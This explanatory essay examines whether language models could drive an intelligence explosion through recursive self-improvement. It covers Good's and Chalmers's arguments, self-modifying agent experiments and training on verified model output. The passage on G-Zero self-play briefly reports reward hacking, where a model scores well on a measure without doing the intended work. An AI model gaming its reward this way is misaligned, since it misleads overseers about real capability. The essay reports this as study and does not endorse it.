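# Intelligence explosion driven by language models: what recursive improvement would require

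## What an intelligence explosion is, and what one round of improvement involves

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress that comes from AI systems helping to build better AI systems. The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea in the 1960s, imagining a machine that designs its own successors. Today the discussion concerns language models, which are neural networks that companies train first to predict text and then to answer, reason and act. Chan, Winter and colleagues report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them.

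The wider process, in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help more, is usually called recursive self-improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the term very broadly. It includes everything from cases where people still do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it, whether the gains quickly fizzle out or explode. In that broad sense, recursive self-improvement is already under way. Whether it leads to an explosion depends on how much each improvement helps produce the next one.

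### Good's argument

*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) describes an early version of the idea. Good imagined engineers first building a machine with no more potential intelligence than a little lizard. A machine to match a human baby would cost many times as much, but one to match the baby Newton would cost only a few per cent more than that. People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. An "explosive" development in science would follow, by which Good meant one far faster than ever before.

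*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the famous version of the argument. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that leaves human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

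Good's argument is fairly solid up to the word "unquestionably". The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explains why in *The Singularity*. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, then that machine, as a better designer than any person, can design something better than itself. But this shows only that the machine can design one successor. It doesn't show how much better the successor would be, how long the work would take, or whether the successor could design a better machine in turn. Ord points out that Good assumes it could.

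Chalmers restates Good's argument as numbered premises, which makes its unproved assumption easy to find. Let AI₁ be the first system more intelligent than its creator, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. An explosion needs a chain AI₂, AI₃ and so on, in which each system exceeds its maker by at least δ. The chain continues only if a system that is significantly more intelligent than its maker can also create something significantly more intelligent than its maker could have created. This depends on the assumption that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis.

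The thesis could fail if intelligence has a ceiling, if returns diminish, or if a more intelligent system is no better at design. With diminishing returns, a 10 per cent increase in intelligence might yield only 5 per cent at the next generation and 2.5 per cent at the one after. In 1962 Good considered it "odds on" that there is no ceiling. He also considered a machine that refuses to design its own replacement, and answered that it could still improve itself by acquiring new equipment, but neither reply deals with diminishing returns.

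Chalmers also shows that the argument can work with weaker assumptions. The thesis only has to hold for as many steps of δ as it takes to reach superintelligence, say a hundred. The argument also works without a single quantity called intelligence, as long as some capacity amplifies itself and the abilities people care about rise along with it. A capacity amplifies itself if systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with more of it. For language models, the obvious candidate is skill at AI research. However, an argument that works on one scale of intelligence will fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. A "10 per cent gain" therefore means little unless we know what is being measured and on what scale.

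Economists who model the loop raise the same objection. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote Good's "unquestionably" and reply that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the loop runs short of some input. They add that some writers today make a similar leap by treating full automation of AI research as sufficient for acceleration. In *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) reported Chan and colleagues as saying that models able to automate their own improvement "will create" an explosion. Chan and colleagues wrote "could", and Olson's article notes further down that they think the outcome is far from certain.

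### How developers make a language model

In pretraining, the first stage, the network goes through a very large collection of text, much of it from the internet, and predicts each next fragment. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, to make the correct continuation more probable. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.

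Post-training then changes the same weights further. Some of it trains the model to imitate expert demonstrations. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, the attempts are scored, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. A score that comes from an automatic check, such as a software test or a proof checker, is called a verifiable reward. Recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on reinforcement learning with such rewards, and developers increasingly rely on post-training for improvements, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of an international scientific assessment.

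The last component is the scaffold, the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs it as an agent. A scaffold lets a model edit a file, run the code, read the error message and try again. Developers can improve the scaffold without changing the model's weights, so they don't need a training run.

All this work uses a company's stock of chips. Chips that are training the next model can't be used at the same time to test research ideas (experiment compute) or to run finished models, including the ones that do research (inference compute).

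### One round of improvement

A single pass of the loop has five steps. Suppose the aim is a model that is better at finding faults in code.

1. Propose a change. A researcher, or an AI agent, suggests that a different mixture of code and prose in the pretraining data would help.
2. Build it. Someone writes the code, prepares the data and trains a small model on the new mixture.
3. Test it. The small model attempts a set of debugging tasks, and so does an otherwise identical model trained on the old mixture. The difference between their scores is the measured gain.
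4. Keep it. If the gain looks real, the developers adopt the new mixture for the next full-sized model.
5. Use it in the next round. The new model goes to work on AI research, where it helps to propose, build or test the next change.

The process is still a loop if people carry out any of these steps. The first four are ordinary research and development. Only the fifth makes the process recursive, and many worthwhile changes fail at that step. For example, a change that improves a model's prose style may pass its test and reach millions of users, but it won't improve the next round of research.

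How long a round takes depends on which part of the system changes. A new scaffold can be used as soon as it passes its tests, but a change to pretraining has to wait for the next long training run.

### Gains that end, gains that repeat and gains that compound

Some improvements can be made only once. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples from the history of language models: removing duplicated text from training data scraped from the web, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on. AI systems also find one-off gains. Ord's list of early cases of AI contributing to AI research includes a more efficient algorithm for multiplying matrices, found in 2022. Faster multiplication makes training cheaper, but it does not by itself make the system that found the algorithm better at finding others.

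A gain is repeatable if the method that produced it works about as well the next time. Writing new tasks with automatic checks and training the model on them would be one such method, as long as each batch improves the model as much as the last.

The gains that matter most for an intelligence explosion are those that make the next gain larger, faster to obtain or achievable with fewer resources. For example, a model that is better at choosing experiments may find a bigger improvement in the next round than its predecessor found in this one.

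Three short series show how much these cases differ. Each starts from a capability of 100, on any scale, and gains 10 per cent in the first round. The fading series is Chalmers's example of diminishing returns. A strictly one-off improvement would fade faster, with gains of 10, 0, 0.

| Series | Gain in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Level after 3 rounds | Level after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | 10%, 5%, 2.5% | 118 | 121 |
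| Steady | 10%, 10%, 10% | 133 | 259 |
| Accelerating | 10%, 12%, 14.4% | 141 | 953 |

The fading series never reaches 122. The steady series grows exponentially, doubling about every seven rounds, which is fast by most standards, but its percentage growth rate stays constant. In the accelerating series, each percentage gain is 1.2 times the one before. After three rounds it would be hard to tell from the steady series, especially with noisy measurements, but after ten its level is nearly four times that of the steady series.

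The table covers only gains that grow in size. A loop can also accelerate when every gain is the same size, if each round takes less time than the last, or if each round costs less, so that the same budget pays for more rounds.

It also matters what keeps a series of improvements going. Chan and colleagues describe recent AI progress as rapid but largely steady, but developers were also adding chips very quickly during those years. The record therefore does not show that the loop would sustain steady progress on its own. If the number of chips and researchers had been frozen, the same research might have produced the fading series. For this reason, most formal definitions hold outside inputs fixed.

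### Competing definitions

Three recent papers define "intelligence explosion" differently. Chan and colleagues mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the weaker case in which AI systems are enough to accelerate progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Tadepalli defines a software intelligence explosion as a self-sustaining acceleration of this kind, with computing power and human labour fixed. This definition also requires the growth rate to keep rising in proportion as the technology improves, which excludes a temporary spurt.

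Some equations reach infinity in a finite time, a property known as a finite-time singularity. For example, if the first round of improvement takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. Physical limits would stop any real process well before that, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the infinity to happen. In Tadepalli's model, a finite-time singularity occurs under exactly the same conditions as sustained acceleration, but in other models the conditions differ.

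The difference between acceleration and an explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense matters more in practice. In the accelerating series above, the fourteenth round brings a gain of 107 per cent, more than seven rounds would have brought at the opening rate. If each round takes a month, the loop reaches the fourteenth in a little over a year, and years of progress shrink into months. If each round takes a year, reaching it takes thirteen years. Both loops accelerate and sustain themselves, but for the first decade only the monthly one would look anything like an explosion.

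Chan and colleagues regard self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-driven explosion. This seems right for an explosion that lasts longer than a brief burst, but it is slightly too strong as a general requirement. Suddenly adding a very large number of AI researchers might produce a one-off gain of several years of progress within months, even if the pace then declined.

From here on, "intelligence explosion" means years of AI progress in months or less, as Chan and colleagues define it. "Self-sustaining acceleration" means progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs, and "finite-time singularity" refers only to the mathematical case. Chan and colleagues concede that an explosion is hard to define precisely, since someone has to decide how to measure a year's worth of progress. The advantage of their definition is that people living through such an event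 could recognise it.

### Why software comes first

AI could speed up its own development through better chips as well as better software, and it already assists in chip design. But most of the debate concerns software, which here covers data, algorithms, code and research processes. Chan and colleagues give two reasons for this focus. AI systems are improving quickly at the work that produces software advances, and a better model can be used in research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. Tadepalli similarly assumes a fixed stock of chips, because new chips are unlikely to be part of the loop over the short periods that worry people.

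Chan and colleagues describe a version of Good's argument in which a workforce of AI systems replaces the single machine. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they amount to a larger research staff. This staff produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Older technologies also helped improve themselves. Better computer chips, for example, ran better tools for designing chips, but people still did most of the work between one generation and the next. The difference now may be how much of that work AI takes over.

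Whether such a loop would repeat and accelerate depends on several conditions, and failure at one can cancel success at the others. An improvement has to last, in the weights or somewhere else the next round can use it. The AI systems need something else to learn from once human text and demonstrations run short, and they have to be good enough at research to find improvements worth keeping. Tests must reject false gains and catch faults before a model passes them to its successors. Each round has to add enough to more than offset diminishing returns, a balance that economists express in a growth equation. Tasks that AI cannot do may hold up the rest, or the gains may stay confined to AI research. Experiments and the AI systems doing the research share a limited supply of computing power, and every round takes time, some of which greater intelligence may be unable to remove. Evidence from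 inside AI companies in 2026 gives a first, incomplete measure of how strong the loop is under all these conditions together.

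## Where a language model's improvements can be kept

When a language model finds a better way to debug a program, only that program improves. The model's weights don't change, so after the session ends, the next copy of the model starts without the discovery. Recursive improvement requires storing such gains in a lasting part of the system that the next round uses.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, points out that improvements to an answer are lost when the task ends, while changes to the scaffold accumulate indefinitely. If we also count the parts of the system that produce new models, there are five places where a gain can last. The table lists them from quickest to slowest to change, with times given as rough orders of magnitude.

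| Place | What changes | What the next round inherits | Length of a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and context | Text the model reads before it works | Lessons, records of failures, written procedures | Minutes to hours |
| Scaffold | The program around the model | Tools, search methods, memory systems | Hours |
| Weights, through post-training | Some or all of the model's numbers | Skills that need no reminder | Hours for a small model, weeks for a large one |
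| Training code and data pipeline | The software and data that produce models | A cheaper or better way to train later models | Days to test, months to pay off in full |
| Newly pretrained successor | All the weights, and often the network's design | A new model for everything above to build on | Months |

### Notes and context

The simplest way to keep an improvement is as text. After a task, an agent writes down what worked, what failed or a procedure to follow, and the scaffold adds the relevant notes to the model's prompt on later tasks.

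These gains level off partly because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. *What Improves, Who Drives It*, another survey, by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), adds that a growing memory can fill up with duplicate and outdated entries, so the system also has to select which entries to discard. The quality of the notes may be a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues report that on a benchmark called SkillsBench, procedures written by people raised the pass rate by 16.2 points, while those written by language models brought no measurable gain. Several newer methods try to close this gap by having the model revise each procedure based on how well it works.

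### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

Most experiments on recursive improvement change the scaffold. An edit to the scaffold takes effect at once, people can inspect and undo it, and it works even with models whose weights only their developer can change.

These experiments can show that an agent has become better at its tasks, or that it has become better at producing further improvements. Liu and colleagues use the word "improver" for the mechanism that proposes, tests, selects and applies changes. To find out whether the improver has improved, researchers have to run its old and new versions from the same starting system, on the same budget, and compare the results.

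An early example is *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* by Zelikman and colleagues (2023). They started with a short program that prompted a language model for several better versions of a piece of code and returned the best one, then used it to try to improve its own code. With GPT-4, the rewritten improvers produced better solutions than the original, using methods such as genetic algorithms, which combine and mutate promising candidates. Average performance fell from round to round with the weaker GPT-3.5. The experiment covered only a handful of rounds on small problems, too few to show where the gains with GPT-4 would end.

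*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to realistic programming. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real agents, so the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on tests instead.

The system starts with one coding agent, built around a frozen language model, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, favouring high scorers with few descendants. That agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version attempts a set of coding tasks and joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. The archive keeps mediocre agents too, because some lead to better ones several generations later.

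After 80 rounds, the score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. A comparison system, in which the original agent made all the modifications, did worse. This suggests that the evolved agents were better at modifying agents as well as at coding. But modifying an agent is itself a coding task, so we would expect the two skills to improve together. The run was limited to 80 rounds, so it is unknown whether the gains would have continued.

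A high-scoring agent may not produce descendants that perform well. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that therefore guides its search by the performance of an agent's whole line of descendants instead of the agent's own score.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the code that performs tasks and the code that proposes modifications (the improver) into a single program, all of which the agent can rewrite. To test the improver separately, they froze it, gave it 50 attempts to build a better agent for grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, an unfamiliar task, and measured the gain.

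The initial improver had a median gain of zero. Improvers from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine adapted to tasks other than coding also gained almost nothing. But hyperagents that had evolved on two other tasks, judging research papers and designing rewards for robots, achieved a large gain. Their changes to themselves included adding a persistent memory and a way to track past performance.

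This is good evidence that an improver can get better in a way that carries over to new work. But the initial grading agent scored zero because its answers were not in the required format, so part of what the improvers had learned may simply be to notice and correct formatting errors. The language model, the scoring and the rule for choosing parents also stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

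Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, ran a similar test on agents that do AI research. In their system, AIDE², one research agent rewrites another's code. The rewritten agent then works on machine learning, algorithm design and scaffold engineering with a fixed budget, and the rewrite is kept only if it raises the score on data the agent never sees. Over eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, the last at attempt 85. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

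The engineers' agent did all the rewriting during this run, so the improver never changed. Srikanth and colleagues therefore added an "ignition test", in which the agent from attempt 47 did the rewriting. They compared it with the engineers' agent, starting both from the same code. After three runs of 50 steps each, the new improver averaged 0.780 and the engineers' averaged 0.782. The new one reached its final level in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the researchers consider the result inconclusive because there were so few runs.

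The final scores may also be close to the highest that rewriting the scaffold can achieve with this particular model on these tasks. Both averages are almost exactly the same as the score at the end of the first run.

### Weights, through post-training

Post-training stores a gain in the weights, so the model has the skill without reading a note about it. The skill uses no context and survives a change of scaffold. But training can damage existing abilities, and it is hard to trace a gain to a particular example. With reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, the extent of the gains depends on the learning signal.

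Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared scaffold changes with training in *MetaRSI / RSI2*. Their system improves an open model with 35 billion weights. The model proposes the changes, writes the training data and plans the schedule, and the only outside signal is an automatic check of its answers. On four benchmarks in coding, science and mathematics, scaffold changes alone gained 6.6 points on average and training alone gained 3.9. On the same budget, a schedule that combined the two with newly written training data gained 10.9.

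Keeping improvements in both the scaffold and the weights works because the two have different strengths. Suppose the model often declares a task finished without checking its work. A new instruction in the scaffold fixes this at once. Training can then make checking a habit, and the system deletes the instruction to free up space. Each training run starts again from the original model and uses all the data collected so far, so much of what passes from one round to the next is data.

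Tan and colleagues also tested the improver. After the first round, they continued from the same improved system twice, once with the original improver and once with a version the system had revised based on that round. The revised improver added 7.2 points, and the original added 4.9. This is among the clearest evidence so far that an improver has become better at improving, although the resources used to revise it came from a separate budget.

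Even so, the gains faded. With the revised improver they fell from 7.2 points in the second round to 1.4 in the fifth, which means that each gain was on average about 0.58 times the one before. If that ratio held, all later rounds together would add only

1.4 × 0.58 / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 1.9 points.

Without revision, the gains fell from 4.9 points to 0.7. By the same calculation, the total would eventually reach about 28 points with the revised improver and between 21 and 22 without it. A better improver led to larger gains and a higher ceiling, but the series still resembles Chalmers's example of diminishing returns.

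This fading could be partly due to the tests, since scores cannot rise above 100. When Tan and colleagues let six frontier models improve their own scaffolds, the average gains over three rounds were 7.3, 2.8 and 1.2 points, but the average score had already reached 91.3. The smaller model had more room to improve, but its gains also shrank as its average rose from about 40 to 66 over five rounds.

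### The training code and data pipeline

A change to the training pipeline can benefit every model trained afterwards. Such a change might be a better data filter, a new set of tasks with automatic checks, or code that uses the chips more efficiently.

A company can also improve its models without improving its pipeline. Chen and colleagues describe a problem called "scientific amnesia", in which repeated training campaigns preserve what the model has learned but build up no knowledge of how to run the next campaign better.

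Gemini language models have helped to speed up the training of later Gemini models through AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which Gemini proposes programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) reported that the system had found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, the operations that dominate the training of Gemini models. The relevant code ran 23 per cent faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

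The loop is closed, but its effect is small, since halving the cost of training would take 69 successive savings of 1 per cent. As with the matrix algorithm of 2022, the saving helps to find further savings only if the developers use the spare computing power for a better model. The developers described the gains as moderate and said that improvements take months to feed back into AlphaEvolve. This kind of saving is also limited, because code can't run faster than the chips allow.

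### A newly pretrained successor

Pretraining a successor replaces all the weights, but notes, scaffolds and pipelines can carry over because they consist of text, code and data. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found, for example, that features discovered by the Darwin Gödel Machine also helped agents built on other models. What the old model learned in post-training does not carry over automatically, so developers have to repeat post-training on the successor, but they can reuse the tasks, checks and data.

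The choice of model can matter more than a round of work on the scaffold. When Tan and colleagues tested frontier models on a benchmark of command-line tasks, one round raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 66.3 to 75.5, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4 and 84.5 before any work on the scaffold. A new model can also make further improvements to the scaffold possible, since it may be able to use tools and methods that its predecessor could not.

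Zhang, Hu and colleagues imagine agents that rewrite their own training scripts and train a new model, but they left this out of their scaffold experiments because of the computing power it would require. The experiments therefore don't show where gains from successive pretrained models would level off.

### Does a system have to represent itself?

Agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine read and edit their own code. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that a system may need a similar ability, introspection, before it can sustain recursive improvement on its own. By introspection they mean the ability to simulate and evaluate its own operation.

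The argument starts with the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied machines that build other machines. Von Neumann thought that a machine above some critical level of complexity can build others at least as complex as itself, while a machine below that level can build only simpler ones. A machine that reproduces itself needs a working mechanism and a description of that mechanism.

The formal part rests on a result in the theory of computation, Kleene's second recursion theorem. Take any computable procedure Q that receives the text of a program and an input y. The theorem guarantees that there is a program p for which

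φₚ(y) = Q(p, y),

where φₚ(y) is the output of p on input y. In other words, p behaves as if it had been handed its own text. A program can therefore contain a full description of itself without infinite regress, and it can use that description to simulate itself and plan changes. The paper argues that current language models have only "quasi-introspection", because nothing shows that they have complete access to their own workings.

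But a model could build a separate successor without knowing its own weights. It would need a recipe for the successor and a way to test whether the result is better. Human researchers created language models without a description of their own brains. In AIDE², Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote the code of agents that ran on a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, and neither model had to represent its own weights.

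The introspection paper allows for this reply. It says the description must cover "the computational unit undergoing improvement". If that unit is the model alone, today's models probably don't meet the condition, but a loop that builds successors avoids the problem. If the unit is the whole development system, most of the description already exists as training code, data and scaffold, which an AI agent can read and edit. Either way, the condition does not rule out recursive improvement by models like today's.

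Kleene's theorem shows that self-describing programs are possible, but it does not show that improvement requires them. The paper accepts part of this, calling introspection a "candidate" necessary condition and saying that its verdict on current models does not follow from the theorem alone. Self-knowledge could still be very useful, because a model that could predict which change would fix its own faults would need fewer experiments in each round.

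### Has any system kept improving?

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) states that no architecture has demonstrated sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement, and that every experiment has produced modest gains over one or two cycles and then plateaued. It adds that even in evolutionary loops, people define which changes are possible and how success is measured.

The claim about one or two cycles no longer holds. AIDE² accepted seven successive rewrites, and the system built by Tan and colleagues was still improving in its fifth round. Hyperagents also weaken the point about human design, because they rewrite the procedure that proposes changes. In at least two of these experiments, the improver became measurably better at making improvements.

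The broader claim still holds for the experiments described here. None shows gains that grow from round to round, and the gains shrank in the one that measured a revised improver over five rounds. People also chose the tests used to judge progress. Liu and colleagues similarly conclude in their survey that a better improver over a few generations does not establish sustained acceleration.

However, this is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it may seem, because most of these experiments froze the language model and changed only the program around it. We should expect such gains to run out, since there are only so many ways to improve the program around a fixed model. An explosion would also involve better training methods and new models, which these experiments mostly left out. AI companies may have tried more, but as Chen and colleagues note, outsiders see only what the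 companies publish.

Tan and colleagues offer another explanation for the fading. They use the term "closed amplifier" for a loop that only rearranges a model's existing abilities. Such a loop can store good habits in a scaffold or in the weights, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. To gain that knowledge, the loop needs outside information, such as a document or the result of a test or experiment.

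## How a model can learn from its own output

Language models learn most of what they know from text that people wrote. Chan and colleagues report that, if present trends continue, new internet data will arrive too slowly after 2028 to sustain even today's pace of AI progress. Models can also imitate solutions written by experts, such as a mathematician's proofs, but experts can only write out solutions they are able to find. Such demonstrations may therefore be of little use to a model that already surpasses the experts.

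A model can instead produce its own training material. It can write solutions in almost any quantity, but recursive improvement also requires something that makes the next model better than the one that wrote them.

### What a checker adds

Suppose a model trains on everything it writes. Let p(y) be the probability that it gives answer y to a certain question. Training on that answer moves the weights in the direction ∇log p(y), which makes the answer more likely. Averaged over the model's own answers, the movement is

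Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The pushes towards different answers cancel out, and only random sampling errors remain. If 20 per cent of the model's answers are right, so are 20 per cent of its training examples, and the trained model will do no better.

A checker can select which of a model's outputs are used for training. For example, a model might make ten attempts at each of 1,000 problems and get 2,000 of the 10,000 attempts right. The next model then trains only on the attempts that the checker accepts.

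| Checker | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share of kept answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2,000 | 0 | 100% |
| Accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones | 1,800 | 800 | 69% |
| Tosses a coin | 1,000 | 4,000 | 20% |

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the generation-verification gap as the accuracy gained from this selection. Here the gap is 80, 49 and 0 points. One round of training can raise accuracy on these problems by roughly that much if the new model imitates the kept answers well. The gain is usually smaller on new problems, since it depends on how far the methods carry over.

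A model that solves 20 per cent of 1,000 problems may have a 20 per cent chance on each one, or it may always solve 200 and never solve the other 800. In the first case, ten attempts at each problem will produce at least one right answer to about 89 per cent of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰). In the second, even a perfect checker will find no right answers to the 800 for the model to train on.

A model can act as its own checker if it recognises right answers more easily than it produces them. Song and colleagues tested this with small sudoku puzzles. The largest Qwen-2 model solved 8.8 per cent of them, and using its own judgement to select among its answers added 17 points. The three smaller models gained almost nothing, perhaps because checking a sudoku also takes reasoning. On trivia questions, the gain was below one point at every size.

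In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught open models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and found that the models could recognise a right answer before they could produce it. The gap usually closed with further training. Self-checking might therefore help a model produce facts it has half learned, but it can't supply facts missing from its training data.

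Song and colleagues also repeated the cycle on school mathematics problems, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for models with 7 to 72 billion weights. The imperfect checker in the table shows one way this can happen. If it always makes the same mistakes, the second model produces only answers that the checker already accepts, so there is nothing left to filter and accuracy stays at 69 per cent. If its mistakes were random and independent in each round, accuracy would rise to 95 per cent.

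A better model makes fewer obvious errors, so its remaining mistakes are harder to catch. Song and colleagues found that the gap between checking and generation shrank when a stronger model wrote the answers and grew when a stronger model checked them. For a loop to continue, checking has to improve along with generation.

### From board games to self-written problems

The best-known precedent is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that in 2017 reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. At each turn, a search through possible continuations found better moves than the neural network would have chosen alone. The network then learned to predict those moves and the eventual winner, which made later searches stronger.

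Schaul (2024) explains in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* that self-play worked so well because the game provides unlimited experience and feedback on who won. The opponent also improves at the same rate as the player, so the task never becomes too easy.

AlphaZero needed almost no information from outside. The rules of chess already determine which moves are best, and the program lacked only the result of a very long calculation. Much of mathematics is similar, since theorems follow from axioms, but someone has to observe a drug's side effects. A model can therefore learn much more from its own output in some subjects than in others.

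**Self-training on filtered answers.** In STaR (2022), a language model writes out its reasoning on problems with known answers, trains on the attempts that reach the correct answer, and repeats. This is the procedure in the table above, with the answer key as the checker. Chen and colleagues note in their survey that such a filter also admits attempts that reach the right answer by luck, despite faulty reasoning.

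Self-Rewarding Language Models trains a model without an answer key. The same model writes several responses and judges them, and training favours the ones it rates highest. Both the writing and the judging can improve, but both have the same blind spots. The survey also describes an experiment, Mirror Loop, in which models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. New information per round fell by 55 per cent as the models increasingly reworded their earlier output. A single verification step in the third round restored progress.

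**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.** This approach keeps the automatic check and also learns from failed attempts. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of attempts at each problem and gives each attempt an "advantage",

A = (r − r̄) / σ,

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the group's average and σ is its standard deviation. With two right answers in ten, r̄ is 0.2 and σ is 0.4, so each right attempt gets +2 and each wrong one gets −0.5. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all ten attempts fail, every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the hardest problems, which the model most needs to learn from, then provide no signal.

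DeepSeek-R1-Zero made the method famous in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek built it by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without worked examples of reasoning to imitate. The resulting model scored 77.9 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did the same with a model of a trillion weights, which scored 89.1 per cent. A version about a tenth of the size scored only about 72 per cent, despite more training steps.

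Tang and colleagues then collected the large model's shortest correct solutions, trained the original pretrained model on them and resumed reinforcement learning. On the 2026 AIME, the score rose from 84.2 to 88.1 after training on the solutions and to 92.5 after the second stage of reinforcement learning. No person had to demonstrate any reasoning, although the training still relied on problems with reference answers.

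A model that keeps training on the same problems eventually stops getting better at new ones. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on about 7,500 mathematics problems, going through the set 20 times. After the fifth pass, its success rate on those problems rose from 69 to 77 per cent, but its accuracy on separate test problems stayed at about 72 per cent.

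Absolute Zero, a system from 2025, has a model write problems as well as solve them, and runs code to check both the problems and the solutions. In the related R-Zero, a "Challenger" learns to pose problems at the edge of what a "Solver" can do. The problems get harder as the Solver improves, much as AlphaZero's opponent got stronger as AlphaZero improved.

Several 2026 systems extend the idea. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) applies it to optimisation problems, using a mathematical solver as the check. A model with 8 billion weights trained this way outperformed GLM-5, a general-purpose model with 744 billion. The result is striking, but the field is narrow and has an excellent checker.

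*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) uses self-play for pretraining itself. One part of the system searches for programs whose output is useful training data, and a learner trains on that output. Neither part trains on natural data, yet the learner's predictions on several natural datasets improved predictably as the researchers added computing power. Evidently, pretraining teaches some general structure that computation alone can supply, though facts about the world would still have to come from elsewhere.

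Without a reliable check, self-play is much less stable. *G-Zero* (2026) tried it on open-ended tasks and reported results for two rounds. In an exploratory third round, one model's responses became so short that a quality filter rejected all 1,994 candidate training pairs. The paper attributes this partly to reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to reward.

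### What a closed loop needs

Schaul argues that an AI agent can master any skill inside a closed system, one that takes in nothing from outside, if its feedback is informative and matches the real goal, its experience covers a broad enough range, and it has enough capacity and resources.

Schaul gives the example of a system that looks for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved at the time. The system works through a list of theorems and can add new statements as stepping stones for later proofs. A proof checker rejects its errors. The system might eventually find the proof without any new information from outside.

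If the feedback is poor, the system changes without improving. A common result is a self-confirming loop, in which the model and its judge make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues' survey reports that when the reward depends on the model's own confidence, training reinforces the errors the model is most sure of. More rounds of training make this worse because the model becomes even more confident.

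If coverage is too narrow, the loop loses diversity. A model that sets its own problems may settle on a few types that earn a reward, and its solver then stops learning anything new. A model's solutions can also become less varied. Song and colleagues found that with each round, their models became more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts but less likely to solve it in many.

An extreme form is model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated in *Nature*. According to the survey, models that train repeatedly on their own output lose the rare parts of the original data and then degenerate. Suppose a useful method appears in 1 per cent of human texts, and each new model trains on only 100 texts by its predecessor. The chance that none of them contains the method is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. Once a model has lost the method, its successors can't recover it from that model's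 output. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain much rarer material.

Keeping human data in the mixture prevents this. If half of each training set is human text and half is model output, and the method makes up a share s of the model output, its expected share in the next training set is

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × s.

Even if s has fallen to zero, the share recovers to 0.5 per cent in the next training set and 0.75 per cent in the one after, and it approaches the original 1 per cent. The survey concludes that purely closed loops degrade but that no practical system has to be one. Nobody has established how little outside data would be enough. Retaining human data only protects what the model already has, but to improve, the loop still needs a check that separates better outputs from worse ones.

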